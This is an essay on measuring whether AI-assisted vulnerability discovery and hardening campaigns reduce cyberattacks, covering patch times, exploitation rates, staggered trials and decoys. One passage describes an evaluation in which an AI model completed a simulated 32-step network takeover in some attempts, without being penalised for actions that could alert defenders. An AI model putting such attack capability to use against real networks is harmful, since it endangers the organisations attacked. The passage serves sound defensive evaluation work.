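The time software makers take to fix flaws is a better measure. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, sampled 1,417 notices from the Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to makers and gives them 120 days to fix them. The median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure is based on only 28 fixes. Google's Chrome team became slightly faster, and it fixed flaws credited to AI systems in a median of 16 to 26 days.

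These medians leave out flaws that nobody fixed. According to *SoK*, outside maintainers fixed only 5–26% of the flaws reported to them in bulk. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) therefore wants companies to calculate the ratio of fixed to confirmed flaws for each product release.

A company can improve this ratio by searching less. If it has fixed 60 of 100 known flaws, its score is 60%. If it had never run the scanner that found 20 of the unfixed ones, its score would be 75%. Sistany would make companies publish what they scanned and how, so that buyers could spot this. He also expects the unfixed flaws to be worse than a random sample, because teams do the easy repairs first and the harder ones often involve a product's basic design. Since 11 September 2026, European law has required makers to report a flaw within 24 hours once attackers are exploiting it, but they don't have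 to report flaws they have chosen not to fix unless attackers are exploiting them.

Installed patches are closer to what matters. Sistany cites a Verizon report which found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. The median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days. But Qualys, a security firm that contributed data to the report, found that staff closed the cases they dealt with as quickly as before, in a median of nine days, while the number of cases grew by 78% to 527 million.

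If Verizon's percentages applied to Qualys's counts, staff would have fixed about 112 million cases in 2024 and 137 million in 2025, a 22% increase, and still left more than twice as many open. This is only a rough illustration because the two firms may count differently, but it shows how a team can look steady by one measure and overwhelmed by another. The figures predate Mythos Preview, so they are a useful baseline for 2026.

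### How many published flaws do attackers use?

In October 2026, Cisco Talos's *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) reported that more than 70,000 software flaws had been published that year by the end of September, up 105% on a year earlier. Additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rose by only 37%, after a 30% rise the year before. The number of newly catalogued exploited flaws per published flaw therefore fell by about a third.

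Microsoft's figures show an even larger gap. Its September release covered 975 flaws, of which attackers had used three, or 0.3% (Dontje, 2026, *There's only so much code*). Its October release covered 1,415, of which attackers had used one, or 0.07% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

This is strong evidence that the number of published flaws is a poor measure of danger, but weaker evidence that the danger is small. Talos gave the October figure on the day Microsoft released the patches, so it could not include attacks by people who studied the patches afterwards. CISA's catalogue covers only attacks that somebody noticed and confirmed. One flaw can also matter more than a thousand others if it is in software as common as PHP.

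Hinton points out that Talos's post recommends Cisco products, but that is little reason to doubt the low counts, because a company selling protection gains more by alarming customers than by reassuring them. About a third of the exploited flaws dated from 2025 or earlier, which Rosendahl took as a sign that many organisations are still not installing old patches.

### The time to the first attack

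The time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack shows how long organisations have to install a patch. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in its data began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). For severe flaws, the average was three days (Rapid7, *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks*).

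These figures cover only flaws that attackers used, so they can get worse when defence improves. Suppose attackers use ten flaws, five one day after disclosure and five after 29 days, for an average of 15 days. If everyone then installs patches within two weeks, the five late attacks fail and the average drops to one day, even though the number of successful attacks has halved.

The measure also depends on how quickly investigators notice attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared exploited flaws in the products of Project Glasswing's original members with those in the products of Chinese firms. The median time from a flaw's disclosure to public evidence of an attack was zero days for the members and 175 days for the Chinese firms, many of whose exploited flaws were in routers and cameras. Attackers may have been slower to use the flaws in the Chinese products,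 or investigators may have been slower to notice the attacks.

### Intrusions and losses

Counting intrusions comes closer to measuring harm, but many victims never discover or report them, and the results depend on which victims are studied. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that exploited flaws started 20% of breaches in a Verizon report and 33% of cases in a Mandiant report because the two firms studied different victims. Verizon's share has since risen to 31%, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*. That 11-point rise is smaller than the 13-point gap between the firms, so comparing one firm's old figure with the other's new one could show a misleading trend.

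AI's role is especially hard to measure. Townsend (2026) reported in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* that AI appeared in 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026. The true share could be much higher, because an attacker who writes an exploit with AI and then runs it by hand may leave no trace of the AI.

Financial losses measure what people care about most. An analysis of about 70,000 American cyber insurance claims found that the median cost of a breach had nearly doubled since 2019, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon Business Study Finds Median Breach Costs Have Nearly Doubled Since 2019* (2026). However, claims leave out uninsured organisations, which probably include many of the small ones that a hardening campaign most needs to reach. A median also doesn't show how many breaches there were or how bad the worst ones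 were. A fair account would include the cost of outages from faulty patches, since hardening causes those losses.

### Exercises against AI attackers

Planners can test hardening with simulated attacks instead of waiting for real ones. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network in which a full takeover takes 32 steps. According to Mosk, Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for an earlier Anthropic model. A hospital group could run the same model against a copy of its own network before and after hardening. If successful takeovers fell from eight in ten attempts to two in ten, the hardening would have helped against that model, and the group could repeat the test when a better model appears.

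But an exercise can make attackers look too strong. The institute's network had no active defenders, and Sistany notes that the test did not penalise the model for actions that might have alerted defenders. An exercise can also make the defence look too strong, because a copied network may leave out the forgotten machine or shared password that a real intruder would use.

### Does faster patching help?

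Trend Micro reported in 2025 that organisations that cut their patching time from 30 days to 7 had 34% fewer breaches, according to Tech.co's *Businesses Failing to Prevent Cybersecurity Attacks, Says Report*. Trend Micro sells security products, which is one reason to treat the figure with caution. A more important reason is that an organisation that can patch in a week probably also has more staff and better passwords, so faster patching may account for only part of the difference.

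Earlier research on the most capable attackers was less encouraging. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) examined campaigns by such attackers, many linked to governments, between 2008 and 2020. About one in four campaigns could have succeeded even against an organisation that installed every update on the day of its release. A follow-up, *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023), argued that organisations that test every new release before installing it do far more work than those that update only in response to published flaws, but face about the same risk. These results may not apply to ordinary criminals, or to attackers who can use AI to turn a patch into an exploit within hours.

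None of these studies assigned organisations to patch quickly or slowly, so they cannot separate the effect of patching quickly from the effects of everything else that careful organisations do.

### Staggered access

When a campaign cannot reach everyone at once, the organisations it has not yet helped can serve as a comparison group. Mosk compared 13 large American members of Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules excluded, for six months on either side of the launch. The members' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or roughly 36 extra flaws per member each month. He found no effect when he repeated the test with a launch date one year earlier, which makes it less likely that the two groups' disclosure rates were already diverging.

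The share of the members' flaws that attackers exploited within a month started at 1.4% and fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms' share. It fell because members were disclosing many more flaws that attackers were not using. The number of exploited flaws did not change detectably when Mosk compared the members with other large firms. He could rule out a doubling of attacks on the members, but not a moderate rise or fall. He also could not see whether customers had installed the patches.

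The groups also affected each other. Outside researchers who had specialised in the members' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' software. Glasswing may therefore have helped firms that had no access to it, and comparing members with those firms would understate its benefit.

Anthropic chose its members, but a government with limited places could choose participants by lottery. The early and later groups would then be similar on average, even in ways nobody measured. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends assigning whole teams or departments, because colleagues talk to each other, and registering the main outcome in advance. A national campaign following this advice would draw lots among hospital groups rather than individual hospitals.

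Researchers have already run controlled tests of cheaper help, such as warnings. Operators who were warned about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, patched faster than a control group, according to *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026). Researchers later found that messages to a direct contact helped but repeated messages did not.

### Decoys, matched organisations and forecasts

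A decoy is a computer that looks useful to an attacker but holds nothing of value. Researchers could put 200 online, patch half of them and leave a known flaw in the others, then record how long it took for each to be broken into. The unpatched decoys would provide evidence that Y2K never did, because researchers could watch unrepaired systems fail without putting anyone at risk. The results would mostly describe automated attacks, though, because a skilled intruder may recognise a decoy, and attackers don't send decoys carefully written phishing emails.

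Where a lottery is impossible, researchers can pair each organisation that hardened early with a similar one that did not. Two paired water utilities might have the same number of customers, the same control software and the same number of machines reachable from the internet. Pairing removes those differences but not ones that nobody recorded, such as how seriously managers take security.

Forecasters can also write down what they expect before a campaign begins. A public system already does this for individual flaws, estimating every day how likely attackers are to use each published flaw within 30 days. Mosk found that Glasswing's extra flaws scored as high as earlier ones, so the predicted number of attacks rose, but the observed number did not. The early scores rely heavily on a flaw's type and on whether exploit code exists, so they may have been too high for flaws of this kind.

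National forecasts are harder to judge. Bridgewater's forecast of a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year is compatible with an attack happening or not happening, and people could argue about what "destabilising" means. Forecasters would do better to predict many smaller events, such as how many hospitals will turn away ambulances each quarter because of an attack. They should give one number with the campaign and one without it. If some organisations are hardened later than others, their results before hardening provide a check on the second number.

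### Six intrusions averted, or none

Suppose a government hardens one group of organisations this year and a second group of the same size next year. Last year, both groups had 10 intrusions per 1,000 organisations.

| Invented example | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Later group | 10 | 18 | +8 |

Intrusions rose by 2 per 1,000 organisations in the early group, but the later group suggests that they would otherwise have risen by 8, which implies that hardening averted 6 intrusions per 1,000 organisations. A critic who looked only at the early group could conclude that hardening had failed, because intrusions rose.

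This assumes that hardening one group did not affect the other. Suppose instead that attackers would have made 15 intrusions per 1,000 in each group without the campaign. Because the early group was harder to enter, they gave up on 3 intrusions there and made 3 more in the later group. The results are again 12 and 18, and the calculation again gives 6. But the two groups together had 30 intrusions, as many as they would have had without the campaign, so it averted none.

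A region with no hardening at all could help distinguish these cases. If similar organisations there had 18 intrusions per 1,000, the reduction of 6 was probably real. If they had 15, the attackers had moved. This works only if the attackers did not also move to that region, which is hard to guarantee on the internet. Researchers could also harden 20% of organisations in some regions and 80% in others. If attackers are moving, unhardened organisations should have more intrusions where most of their neighbours are protected. Even if attackers do move, hardening everyone could be worthwhile, because they would have fewer places to go.

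Chance also makes the estimate of 6 uncertain. If intrusions occur independently, the margin of error is about 14 either way with 1,000 organisations in each group, and about 4 with 10,000. Better monitoring can also distort the count, because a hardened organisation may notice intrusions that it used to miss. Investigators should therefore check a sample from each group with the same tools.

### Deciding beforehand what would count

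Both sides should agree on how to read the results before seeing them. In the example, suppose they expect 18 intrusions per 1,000 without hardening.

| Early group | Later group | Region without hardening | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | The threat was overstated for this period |
| 17 | 18 | 18 | The defence was too weak |
| 12 | 18 | 18 | Hardening averted intrusions |
| 12 | 18 | 15 | Attackers moved to the later group |

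As with Y2K, evidence that the threat was overstated has to come from unprotected systems. It should also come from a period when attackers had access to capable AI. A reasonable test could start when an open-weight model first completes an agreed attack exercise, and run for a year. If unpatched decoys and unhardened organisations were no worse off than before, predictions of a surge in attacks would have been wrong for that year. Rapid7 found that attackers have been slow to adopt AI agents, which counts against predictions of an immediate surge, but this may change.

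If hardened organisations suffer almost as much as the others, the next step is to find out why. If the early group installed only 30% of its patches, it has not really tested hardening. If it installed 95% and intruders still got in, they may have used stolen passwords or previously unknown flaws, which more patching of the same kind would do little to stop.

### Why prevention earns little credit

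Even good evidence that hardening worked may do little for the officials who funded it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in American presidential elections. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though it estimated that $1 of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. People know when they have received relief, but nobody can identify which houses would have flooded without the preparedness spending.

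Hardening is likely to be even less popular than flood defences, because voters cannot see a patch and mostly notice the outages when one goes wrong. An elected official who rushes patches risks blame for those outages and gets no credit for preventing intrusions, which encourages officials to do too little. Y2K managers were spending their employers' money and, according to Quiggin, faced pressure to do too much.

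Y2K officials did get some credit from colleagues. In the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, Senator Bennett praised five people, including Koskinen and Greenspan. Three of the five held appointed posts, so they did not depend on voters. One of the other two, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, had commissioned a study of Y2K in 1996 and urged Clinton to appoint someone to lead the federal work.

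A staggered campaign could make prevention a little easier to see. An official could point to intrusions at hospitals and utilities in the later group as the kind of harm that the early group mostly escaped. The official would also have to justify making the later group wait, which would be easier if a lottery had decided the order.
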